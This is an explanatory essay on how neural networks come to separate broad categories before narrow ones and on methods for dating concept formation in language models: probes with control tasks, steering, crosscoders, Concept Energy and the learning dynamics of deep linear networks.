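# The order in which neural networks learn oppositions, hierarchies and conjunctions

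## What are oppositions, hierarchies and conjunctions inside a neural network?

An artificial neural network begins training with random settings and no categories. By the end, it may separate true statements from false ones (an opposition), place robins among birds and birds among animals (a hierarchy), and respond to a red square but not to a red circle or a blue square (a conjunction). Researchers can save copies of a network as it trains and check which of these structures each copy contains, so they can, at least in principle, measure the order in which the structures form.

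The question came out of research on children. Infants distinguish animals from manufactured objects earlier than they distinguish birds from fish. Rogers and McClelland's *Semantics Without Categorization* cites the psychologists Frank Keil and Jean Mandler, among others, for this finding. People with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what things are, lose the same distinctions in the reverse order: a patient may be unable to tell a robin from a canary and still know that both are birds. However, children learn to say "bird" before either "animal" or "robin", so even in children the order depends on whether one measures naming or the ability to tell things apart.

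Rogers and McClelland explain the broad-to-fine pattern without assuming a mental store of categories. The connections in their simulated network start tiny and random, so a canary and an oak produce nearly the same internal pattern. As the network learns from its wrong predictions, the two patterns slowly become more different.

### The vocabulary of training

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. For a given input, each unit has a value called its activation. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

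A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and the loss is high when the token that actually follows had a low probability. Pretraining is this training on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to bring out a particular behaviour. A checkpoint is a copy of the model from partway through training.

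The activations in one layer form a list of numbers, often thousands long, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of units. The dot product measures how far an input lies along a direction, and it is calculated by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding up the products. Two directions are orthogonal, or perpendicular, if their dot product is zero, and moving along one then leaves the position along the other unchanged. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether they can read a concept from them, usually by finding a direction that tracks the concept. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to see whether the output changes as expected.

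### Oppositions

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Only the animals can move. Each item also has a property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Three contrasts are enough to tell all four apart.

| Axis | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
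|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal–plant | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bird–fish | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree–flower | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Each row is an opposition, a single direction with the two sides of a contrast at opposite ends. The choice of which end is positive is arbitrary. In Saxe and colleagues' analysis, every such axis over items has a matching axis over properties. If animals are at the positive end of the animal–plant axis, the matching property axis has a positive value for "can move" and a negative one for "has roots".

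A network could also keep two separate directions, one for "is an animal" and one for "is a plant". A stone would then score zero on both. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) call "animal or plant" a binary contrast and "animal or not" a binary feature. They prove that, where both features have well-defined vectors, subtracting one vector from the other gives the vector for the contrast. So opposites such as joy and sadness need not have opposite directions in the network. Whether they do depends on whether the direction for sadness distinguishes it from joy or from everything else.

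### Taxonomic hierarchies

A taxonomic hierarchy nests categories by "is a" relations, such as "a canary is a bird" and "a bird is an animal". Park and colleagues define this by set inclusion, so "bird" is subordinate to "animal" if every token that names a bird also names an animal.

Their proposal about geometry requires that steering a model by adding the "animal" vector makes animal words more likely without changing the odds of a bird word against a fish word. Otherwise, the vector would mix "animal" with a narrower concept. From this requirement they prove that the "animal" vector is orthogonal to both "bird" minus "animal" and "bird" minus "fish". In a made-up example, let animal be (1, 0), bird (1, 1) and fish (1, −1). Bird is then animal plus (0, 1), and bird minus fish is (0, 2). Both (0, 1) and (0, 2) have a dot product of zero with animal.

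Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a". They worked only with the model's last layer, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vectors they estimated from 70% of a category's words also picked out the remaining 30%. Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by roughly 170. The log-odds between mammal and reptile words moved by −0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so individual pairs of words did shift even though the average barely did. (At the last layer this result follows directly from the dot products between vectors. It is a second look at the geometry more than a test of behaviour.)

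*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the orthogonality means very little. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues "whiten" the token vectors, rescaling them so that they spread equally in every direction. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, this leaves most vectors nearly orthogonal anyway. The post found the same near-orthogonality for emotion words, for nonsense categories of unrelated objects and for random vectors that didn't come from a trained model.

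An arbitrary category can pass the orthogonality test. Suppose six tokens have orthogonal vectors of length one, and we group three of them (a, b and c) into a category whose vector is their average. The dot product of that average with "a minus the average" is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the category passes the test although we used no information about language to create it.

In a reply, Park agreed that the first version of the paper had too few baselines and described new ones. When a random category replaced the true parent, the cosine (a measure of angle that is zero for orthogonal vectors) was far from zero. Shuffling the vectors among the tokens did not remove the orthogonality, because nested sets of words produce it by themselves, much as in the toy example. But when the researchers estimated parent and child from separately drawn samples of words, which breaks the strict nesting, only the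 real vectors stayed nearly orthogonal. Park also recomputed the emotion example and found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, which means they are, if anything, slightly similar, not opposite.

The later controls restore support for the claim that the geometry reflects meaning. They also show how easily a careless version of the test would falsely detect a hierarchy in an untrained network, which could mislead anyone trying to determine when a network learns one.

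A separate doubt is where the geometry comes from. Nava and Wyart (2026) observe in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They built vectors from that regularity alone and ran Park and colleagues' test on them. The differences between child and parent were close to orthogonal to the parent, as in Gemma. So the pattern is real, but it isn't evidence that the model has special machinery for hierarchies.

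The last layer is also only a small part of a model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) examines the middle layers of four models. It fits a linear map from the activations for a child ("Tokyo") to those for its parent ("Japan"). On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified the right parent in 75% of test cases, averaged over five subject areas, and steering replaced the original parent with a chosen one in 56%. On Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, it identified the parents of organisms with 80% accuracy, but steering them worked only 12% of the time. So a model doesn't always use a hierarchy that a probe can read, at least not through the direction the probe found.

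Mathematics provides a harder test because its categories have exact definitions. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built a vector for each of 97 mathematical structures by averaging a model's activations over texts about it. The vectors showed how closely two structures were related, but they did no better than chance at showing which one included the other. Park and colleagues' orthogonality did not hold either. The models did encode inclusion, since a probe could detect whether an object such as the integers belonged to a given structure, but the averaged vectors did not capture it. A model may therefore encode a hierarchy even when a particular method fails to find it.

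### Part-whole hierarchies

A part-whole hierarchy nests units by composition, as when letters make up words, words make up phrases, and phrases make up sentences. In a hierarchy of kinds, whatever is true of all animals is also true of canaries. Parts and wholes don't share properties in this way. A wing is part of a canary, but it can't sing. Park and colleagues' theorem relies on set inclusion, which part-whole hierarchies lack, so their geometry gives no prediction for sentences or faces.

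The evidence also differs. *Modern GLOM* (2026) discusses how vectors might come to stand for a face, a lip and a nose, and proposes that a single vector could in principle carry a whole scene, including its parts. For language models, most of the relevant work concerns grammar. Places fall somewhere between the two kinds of hierarchy. Tokyo is part of Japan, but the things in Tokyo are also a subset of the things in Japan, just as birds are a subset of animals. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues' method worked about as well on places as on organisms. This is mildly encouraging, but the result does not extend to phrases and sentences.

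### Conjunctions

A conjunction depends on two or more features jointly. If the salmon and the rose are red and the other two items are not, the four items cover every combination of "animal" and "red".

| Item | Animal | Red | Animal AND red | Animal XOR red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AND is true when both features are present, and XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of them is. A single unit can detect AND by adding its two inputs and applying a threshold, but no unit of that kind can detect XOR.

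### Where the three structures overlap

Oppositions, hierarchies and conjunctions overlap inside a network, so it doesn't acquire them one after another as three separate kinds of object. The bird–fish axis in the first table is an opposition, since the canary and the salmon sit at opposite ends. It is also the second level of a hierarchy. And it is a conjunction of sorts, because its value is zero unless the item is an animal, and for animals the sign depends on whether the item has wings or fins.

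Any taxonomy that always branches in two is a set of nested oppositions in this way, with one fewer opposition than it has items at the bottom. Nava and Wyart prove a version of this for their word vectors. Apart from a component that roughly all the words share, the largest component of variation has opposite signs on animals and plants, and the next two split birds from fish and flowers from trees. (A category with three or more branches needs more than one axis.) The components are ordered by size, and we need equations for how networks learn to turn this into an ordering in time.

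Some claims about order therefore need no experiment. A two-way taxonomy cannot be complete before its first opposition exists, so "oppositions come before hierarchies" is partly true by definition. The broad split between animals and plants must also be readable, whatever came before it, by the time the activations for the four items are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). A probe can then read off any grouping of the items, including canary and rose against salmon and oak, which is the XOR column above and not a category anyone uses.

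Before that point, a network could still learn one or both of the narrow distinctions first. A network that had learned only about colour would separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. But it would group the canary with the oak and the salmon with the rose, so no probe could separate the animals from the plants. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks do this or split animals from plants first, and by a clear margin.

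The same goes for conjunctions. "Bird" can be read as "animal AND winged", and a network that computes "bird" from those two features must learn them first. But it might instead rely on feathers, or on the words that tend to appear near "bird". Gangloff looked at mathematical structures that are conjunctions by definition, such as a monoid, which is a semigroup with an identity element. The best weighted sum of the ingredients' vectors accounted for about 20% of the variation in the vector for the whole, and random concepts did nearly as well, at 12 to 17%. This is weak evidence, because it covers only 14 structures and a network could combine ingredients in ways other than a weighted sum. Still, a concept's definition is a poor guide to how a network computes it, and it is safe to assume that the network learns the ingredients first only where someone has shown that it computes the conjunction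 from them.

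## How do researchers date the formation of a concept?

To date a concept, researchers choose a measure, apply it at a series of checkpoints, and choose a rule for which checkpoint counts as the start. The most common rule is to use the first checkpoint at which the measure passes a threshold as the concept's emergence time. The measure and the rule can greatly affect the date. For one concept in one network, two reasonable measures gave dates that differed by a factor of almost five.

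Much of this research uses Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, which published 154 checkpoints from training step 0 to step 143,000. Researchers often test grammatical number, the opposition between singular and plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next verb should be "are", not "is". A model that copies the number of the nearest noun, "cabinet", will get this wrong.

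### Task accuracy

The direct method is to give each checkpoint such prompts and count how often it assigns "are" a higher probability than "is". This measures the model's behavior, but that behavior also depends on the readout, the model's last set of weights, which holds one row of numbers for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the final activations. The rows start out random and must also be learned, so a model could distinguish plural from singular internally before its outputs show it.

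*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested activations and readout separately by combining the activations of one checkpoint with the readout of another. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B gave "is" a higher probability than "are" as the next word in "The keys to the cabinet". With the finished model's readout, the same activations made "are" more likely. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's own answers were still at chance.

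The probe is stronger evidence than the readout swap. Swapping in the final readout raised Pythia-1B's accuracy at step 1,000 from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% when the researchers first rotated that readout to match the early one as closely as possible.

They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned, and compared how well a probe and the model's own output predicted the frequency class of the next token (roughly, how common it is). The gap between the two closed by step 1,024 at normal speed and by step 2,048 when the readout learned at a quarter of that speed, though the final losses were nearly equal. So a date based on behaviour can depend on a training setting that has little to do with the concept. However, the lag is largest very early and matters much less for anything a model learns after the first few percent of training.

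### Probes and control tasks

A probe reads the activations directly, so it avoids the readout, but the probe also learns. Suppose we train one to label words by part of speech. Activations usually reveal the current input word, so the probe could memorise that "canary" is a noun and "sing" is a verb, one word at a time. It would then score well even if the network had nothing resembling a category of nouns.

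*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a control task to measure how well a probe can memorise words. The task gives each word a fixed random label, so "canary" might always count as a preposition. The network had no reason to learn these labels, so the probe can only get them right by memorising. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

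On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe for part of speech scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real labels, but the scores on the random labels show that the second can memorise much more.

Comparing by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a ranking. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The same could happen between checkpoints if word identity is easier to read from one than from another.

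Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a method still reached 74% on random part-of-speech labels, even though other evidence suggested it was selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. I think the objection is fair, because activations that identify a word also determine any label fixed for that word. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that a concept is absent. It leaves open whether the probe relied on the concept or on a shortcut, an interpretation shared by the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

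The control also has to match the shortcut the probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed the steps of a model's written reasoning. The likely shortcut there was a step's position in the chain, so the paper assigned random labels by position rather than by word identity.

Dating a concept also requires running the same probe on the untrained network as a baseline, because random weights preserve a good deal of information about the input, and even some conjunctions are readable at step 0. When He and colleagues dated word categories in the readout, they counted a category as readable only once accuracy was at least 55%, and at least five points above its starting value, for three checkpoints in a row.

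### Steering and other interventions

Steering results from Sakata and colleagues showed that a network doesn't always use the information a probe can read. To test whether it does, researchers either steer the model or remove something from its activations.

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, applied removal to seven language models at eight checkpoints each. They split the activations at a layer into components and searched for a small set that would preserve the model's predictions with the rest removed. The typical set contained 6.6% of the available components, whereas sets chosen to reproduce the activations themselves contained 73%. The smaller sets reproduced almost none of the variation in the activations, yet accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. A probe has access to all of that variation,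 so much of what it can detect may be irrelevant to the model's next prediction.

This shows that a small set of components is enough, though the model may not need those particular ones. The percentages also depend on how heavily the search penalised large sets.

Failed interventions are harder to interpret. Steering at step 500 might fail because the readout can't yet express the concept, or because the researcher used the wrong direction. In Pythia-160M, the directions of most features before roughly step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular to their directions afterward, so a steering vector from the finished model could do nothing at an early checkpoint that already encodes the concept.

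### Crosscoders

Probes and steering require a researcher to choose the concept in advance, but a crosscoder can find candidate concepts without that choice. It extends the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints together, so feature 500 is the same feature at every checkpoint. If we trained a separate dictionary on each checkpoint, feature 500 in one would have no particular relation to feature 500 in the next.

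Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They fed the same text to every checkpoint. For each token, the crosscoder combines the 32 sets of activations into a single list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activations at each checkpoint t with a separate decoder:

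activations at t ≈ W_t × f + b_t

Here b_t is a constant offset, and each column of W_t is the direction of one feature at that checkpoint. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of features with long columns. If a feature helps to rebuild the activations at step 10,000 but not at step 100, training minimises the total penalty by shrinking its column at step 100 to almost zero. The length of the column, called the decoder norm, therefore tracks how the feature grows and fades. By this measure, simpler features show a modest tendency to peak earlier.

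Ge and colleagues checked the decoder norm against probes that predicted when each feature was active. Larger norms went with lower probe error, with an average correlation of −0.87. This is reassuring, but the check is slightly circular because the probes' labels came from the crosscoder itself.

A long column shows that a feature is present, which again doesn't mean that the model uses it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimated how much removing each feature would hurt the correct answer at each of three checkpoints, and calculated each checkpoint's share of the total. A feature with shares of 0, 1 and 0 matters only at the middle one. (They estimated these effects from gradients, which is cheaper than removing thousands of features but less certain.)

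They also warn that the results depend on which checkpoints one includes. In a crosscoder that He and colleagues trained on Pythia-1B's readout weights, 24% of features appeared early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure dropped to 0.02%.

### Concept Energy

The methods so far detect a concept once it has left some trace in the activations or outputs. Another approach is to ask when the loss is sensitive to it. The local learning coefficient, an estimate of a model's effective complexity, uses the shape of the loss to follow a whole model or one of its parts, but it doesn't track a named concept. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, propose a measure that does, which they call Concept Energy. The calculation has five steps:

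1. Train a linear probe for the concept on one layer of one checkpoint. The directions it uses define the concept's subspace. Part of speech, with 16 classes, gets 15 directions.
2. Run ordinary text through the model. For each next-token prediction, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activations. The gradient is an arrow, g, that points towards the change in activations that would raise the loss fastest.
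3. Find the part of each arrow that lies in the subspace. Add up the squared lengths of these parts, then divide by the total squared length of all the arrows. The result, π, is the share of the gradient that falls in the concept's subspace.
4. Divide π by k/d, the share that a random subspace of the same size would capture on average, where k is its number of directions and d is the number of dimensions in the layer. Take the base-2 logarithm.
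5. Do the same for a probe trained on the control task, and subtract.

In symbols:

Concept Energy = log₂[π_real ÷ (k/d)] − log₂[π_control ÷ (k/d)]

Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions per layer, so 15 random directions would capture about 1.5% of the gradient. If the part-of-speech subspace captured 3% and the control subspace 1.5%, Concept Energy would be 1. The measured values are smaller. For part of speech in this model, the median from step 64 onwards was 0.38, meaning the part-of-speech subspace captured about 30% more than the control.

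Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B at 19 checkpoints, with the step number roughly doubling each time. They chose 12 concepts, of which five are lexical, such as how common a token is and how strongly it is associated with the previous token. Four are syntactic: part of speech, a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, the distance between those two words, and the word's depth in the sentence's structure. The three semantic concepts are types of named entity, categories of noun (such as person or location) and categories of verb (such as motion).

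Decodability was dated by the interval in which selectivity rose fastest, and Concept Energy by its first clear peak. Both dates were averaged over layers and counted as tied if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart. In Pythia-410M, the energy peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts and tied for part of speech. In Pythia-1B, it came first for 9, tied for 2, and came slightly later for part of speech.

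The counts shift when Wang and colleagues date the energy differently:

| Date used for Concept Energy | Pythia-410M: earlier / tied / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / tied / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest value | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total positive energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The first row compares the earliest notable event on the energy curve with the largest event on the other curve, which makes the energy more likely to appear first. About 45% of the energy curves for individual layers have more than one peak. Each lexical measure also uses a single direction, which makes it nearly four times as noisy as the part-of-speech measure, so some of the early lexical peaks could be noise. The evidence supports the claim that Concept Energy often rises early, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that it reliably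 rises before the concept becomes decodable. Wang and colleagues also warn that high energy doesn't show that the model uses the concept.

The choice between selectivity and raw probe accuracy made less difference, because scores on the random labels barely changed during training. With raw accuracy, the counts were 10/2/0 and 10/1/1. For distance and depth, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint, since word identity was easier to read than the real answer. It still rose during training, so the rise could be dated, though I wouldn't rely much on those two dates.

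Wang and colleagues also dated subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M. Decodability rose fastest around step 297 and Concept Energy peaked around step 357, which counts as a tie. The model's own accuracy rose fastest around step 1,414. This fits the lag that He and colleagues found, but some of the early rise in the probe's accuracy may have come from looking only at the last word before the verb. That shortcut gives the right answer on 84.7% of the probe's test sentences, and the probe reached 93% only after about 1,000 steps.

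Simple word statistics may start to form before syntactic and semantic concepts. The study compares two dates for each concept and doesn't rank the concepts, but its curves hint at this order. In Pythia-1B, the energy for the probabilities of single tokens and token pairs began to rise at step 16, while the energy for most other concepts stayed near zero until after step 32. The syntactic and semantic concepts then mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, with no clear order between the two groups. The energy for the word statistics tends to rise again late in training, so they don't finish forming first.

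An average over layers can also hide the order. In Pythia-1B, the decodability of single-token frequency rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five layers and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight. The average date falls between these two periods, when hardly any layer was changing at its fastest.

### Thresholds and checkpoint spacing

Even with a perfect measure, the dating rule can decide which concept seems to come first. Here are invented probe accuracies, in percent, for two distinctions:

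| Step | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal–plant | 55 | 72 | 68 | 86 | 92 | 98 |
| Bird–fish | 50 | 60 | 71 | 74 | 75 | 76 |

Four rules give these dates:

| Rule | Animal–plant | Bird–fish | Apparently first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 70% | 200 | 400 | Animal–plant |
| Reaches 90% of its final accuracy | 1,600 | 400 | Bird–fish |
| Rises fastest | 400–800 | 200–400 | Bird–fish |
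| Reaches 70%, using only steps 100, 400 and 1,600 | 1,600 | 400 | Bird–fish |

The relative threshold favours bird–fish because the network never learns that distinction very well, so its threshold is only 68.4%. In the last row, the wider spacing skips the checkpoint where animal–plant first passes 70% but includes the dip at step 400. If both curves only rose, wider spacing could produce a tie under a fixed threshold but couldn't reverse the order. Requiring three consecutive checkpoints above the threshold would guard against a lucky early score, but here it would also put bird–fish first.

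A fixed threshold marks when a distinction becomes good enough to be useful, and a relative one marks when the network has nearly finished learning it, so none of these rules is simply wrong. An order that holds under both is much more convincing than one that depends on a particular rule.

The choice of accuracy threshold can affect whether models appear to learn tasks in the same order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the order in which language models learned 91 simple tasks. With a fixed threshold, the orders agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. The agreement did not hold when the threshold was relative to each model's best score on the task.

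Their checkpoints were also roughly 20 billion training tokens apart. In Pythia-1B, Bayazit and colleagues saw accuracy on subject–verb agreement rise from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. With checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart, that entire rise would happen before the first measurement.

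## Why would training separate broad categories before narrow ones?

A network that starts with small weights tends to learn the strongest patterns of variation in its training data first, and broad distinctions usually account for more of that variation than narrow ones. Breadth has no effect by itself, so the network can learn a narrow distinction first, or one that cuts across the hierarchy, if that distinction is stronger in the data.

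Saxe and colleagues worked this out exactly for deep linear networks. These have two or more layers of weights but no thresholds or other nonlinear steps, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. A single layer could compute anything such a network can, but it learns differently, and the order comes from that difference.

### Splitting the data into modes

The network receives an item and has to predict its properties. This small data set has the same pattern of ones and zeros as one of Saxe and colleagues' simulations:

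| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each item has one property in common with all the others, one in common with its own branch, and one that is private.

A mode is one independent pattern of variation in this table, made up of an axis over items and its matching axis over properties. The strength of a mode is a number called its singular value, s. To find the strengths, we first count how many properties each pair of items shares:

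| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The animal–plant axis is (+1, +1, −1, −1). Its dot product with the canary's row is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The salmon's row also gives 3, and the rows for the oak and the rose give −3. Together, these four products are the original axis multiplied by 3. This multiplier is called the eigenvalue, and its square root is the singular value.

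| Mode | Axis (canary, salmon, oak, rose) | Eigenvalue | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | (+1, +1, +1, +1) | 7 | 2.65 |
| Animal–plant | (+1, +1, −1, −1) | 3 | 1.73 |
| Canary–salmon | (+1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Oak–rose | (0, 0, +1, −1) | 1 | 1 |

The all-items mode doesn't distinguish anything. It captures how common each property is across the four items.

### Why stronger modes come first

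A two-layer network passes each mode through both layers. If the first layer carries a mode with strength c and the second carries it with strength d, the whole network carries it with strength a = c × d. Training moves a from almost zero towards s.

Gradient descent changes c at a rate proportional to d × (s − a), and d at a rate proportional to c × (s − a). So when both are tiny, each layer holds the other back. If c and d start out equal, the two equations combine into one:

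τ × da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Here τ sets the unit of time and depends on the learning rate. The mode grows slowly at first because a is small, then quickly, then slowly again as a approaches s. With a starting strength of a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) ÷ (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Early on, a grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, so a strong mode takes off while a weak one is still negligible. Saxe and colleagues calculate how long a mode takes to rise from a tiny strength ε to within ε of its final value:

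t ≈ (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the singular value. For the four items, with a starting strength of 0.0001 and time in units of τ, the formula gives these percentages of each mode's final strength:

| Time | All items | Animal–plant | Canary–salmon and oak–rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 65 | 4 |
| 4 | 100 | 98 | 23 |
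| 5 | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The animal–plant mode reaches half its final strength at time 2.8, and the two narrower modes do so at time 4.6.

This order causes a temporary mistake. When the network has learned only the all-items mode, its prediction for "a salmon can fly" is 0.25, because one item in four can fly. As it learns the animal–plant mode, the prediction moves towards 0.5, because one animal in two can fly. The prediction peaks at about 0.43 around time 3.5, then falls to zero as the canary–salmon mode grows. Saxe and colleagues find the same rise and fall, and compare it to children's temporary belief that worms have bones. The error on this fact increases for part of training, although the total error never does.

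### What the result depends on

The derivation assumes squared error, a small learning rate, and small starting weights of about equal strength in the two layers. It also assumes that the inputs are unrelated, so the input for "canary" is no more similar to the input for "salmon" than to the input for "oak". Photographs break this assumption, because a canary may look more like a yellow rose than like a salmon. Saxe and colleagues also warn that a network which already has substantial knowledge can learn quite differently, so the formula doesn't carry over directly to fine-tuning.

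Small starting weights matter a great deal. If the starting strength is 0.1 instead of 0.0001, the formula puts the halfway points at 0.8 for animal–plant and 1.1 for canary–salmon. The order survives, but the gap shrinks from 1.8 to 0.3, which widely spaced checkpoints could easily miss. (Weights that large also strain the assumptions behind the formula.)

Depth matters as well. In a single-layer network no second layer holds the first one back, and a mode that starts from zero follows a different curve:

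b(t) = s × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

At time τ, every mode has reached 63% of its final strength. A fixed threshold still makes some modes seem to be learned first. The animal–plant mode passes a strength of 0.5 at time 0.34 and the canary–salmon mode at time 0.69, because the animal–plant mode has a higher final strength. If the threshold is instead a fraction of each mode's final strength, both modes reach it at the same time. In the two-layer network, the animal–plant mode comes first with either kind of threshold.

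### When the broad split wins

For four items, the condition is simple. Let p be the number of properties each item has, q the number it shares with its sibling, and r the number it shares with each item in the other branch. Then:

- The eigenvalue for animal–plant is p + q − 2r.
- The eigenvalue for canary–salmon is p − q.
- The difference between them is 2(q − r).

The broad split therefore comes first whenever siblings share more properties than non-siblings do. The same holds for deeper trees if every branch divides evenly in two and all pairs of items at the same distance in the tree share the same number of properties. At each level, the eigenvalue of the broader split exceeds that of the split just below it by n(q − r), where n is the number of items on each side of the broader split, q is the number of properties shared by two items on opposite sides of the narrower split, and r is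 the number shared by two items on opposite sides of the broader split.

Private properties can shrink the gap between the two learning times without changing their order. They add equally to both eigenvalues, so the difference between the eigenvalues stays the same, but the learning times move closer together. If each of the four items has five private properties instead of one, the eigenvalues are 7 for animal–plant and 5 for the narrower splits. The halfway points are then 1.9 and 2.2, compared with 2.8 and 4.6 with one. In a data set with a lot of detail about individual items, the broad-to-fine order could be nearly invisible.

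Saxe and colleagues prove a similar result for data from a random process resembling evolution. Each property starts at the root of a tree with a value of +1 or −1 and passes down the branches, with a small chance of flipping at each step. In these data, broader splits always have larger singular values. When each category has many branches, the time needed to learn a level grows roughly with the square root of the number of categories at that level. With ten branches per category, each level would take about three times as long to learn as the one above it, if similarity falls by the same amount at each step.

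### When strength and breadth come apart

Now suppose that only the canary and the salmon have five private properties each, while the oak and the rose still have one. The modes change:

| Mode | Axis (canary, salmon, oak, rose) | Eigenvalue | Singular value | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly animals | (1, 1, 0.41, 0.41) | 9.8 | 3.14 | 1.7 |
| Canary–salmon | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 5 | 2.24 | 2.2 |
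| Remaining branch difference | (−0.41, −0.41, 1, 1) | 4.2 | 2.04 | 2.4 |
| Oak–rose | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |

The canary–salmon mode has overtaken the only mode that puts animals and plants at opposite ends. A probe could still separate animals from plants early on, because the strongest mode already gives animals larger values. The overtaking therefore doesn't mean that the network can tell a canary from a salmon before it can tell an animal from a plant.

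At that stage, the network has not yet learned what plants have in common. Until about time 2, its prediction for "has roots" is higher for the canary than for the oak. So the time at which the network appears to distinguish animals from plants depends on the property one tests, and one can't determine it from a list of modes in order of strength.

Grouping by colour reverses the order more cleanly. Suppose each item again has one private property, but the two red items, the salmon and the rose, also share two extra properties, and the canary and the oak share two others. The colour axis then has an eigenvalue of 5, while the animal–plant axis stays at 3. The all-items mode is the same for every item, so it doesn't show whether an item is an animal or a plant. The network will therefore start to separate the canary from the salmon by colour while it still barely distinguishes animals from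 plants. With only one extra property for each colour group, the two axes would have equal eigenvalues.

A network can also learn an intermediate level first. Suppose there are eight items in three levels, and each item has a similarity of 3 with itself and 2 with its nearest sibling. Birds and fish have a similarity of −1, because they have opposite values on many properties, and animals and plants have a similarity of 0. The eigenvalue is then 7 for bird–fish and 3 for animal–plant. Saxe and colleagues suggest that this kind of structure could help explain why children learn the word "bird" so early.

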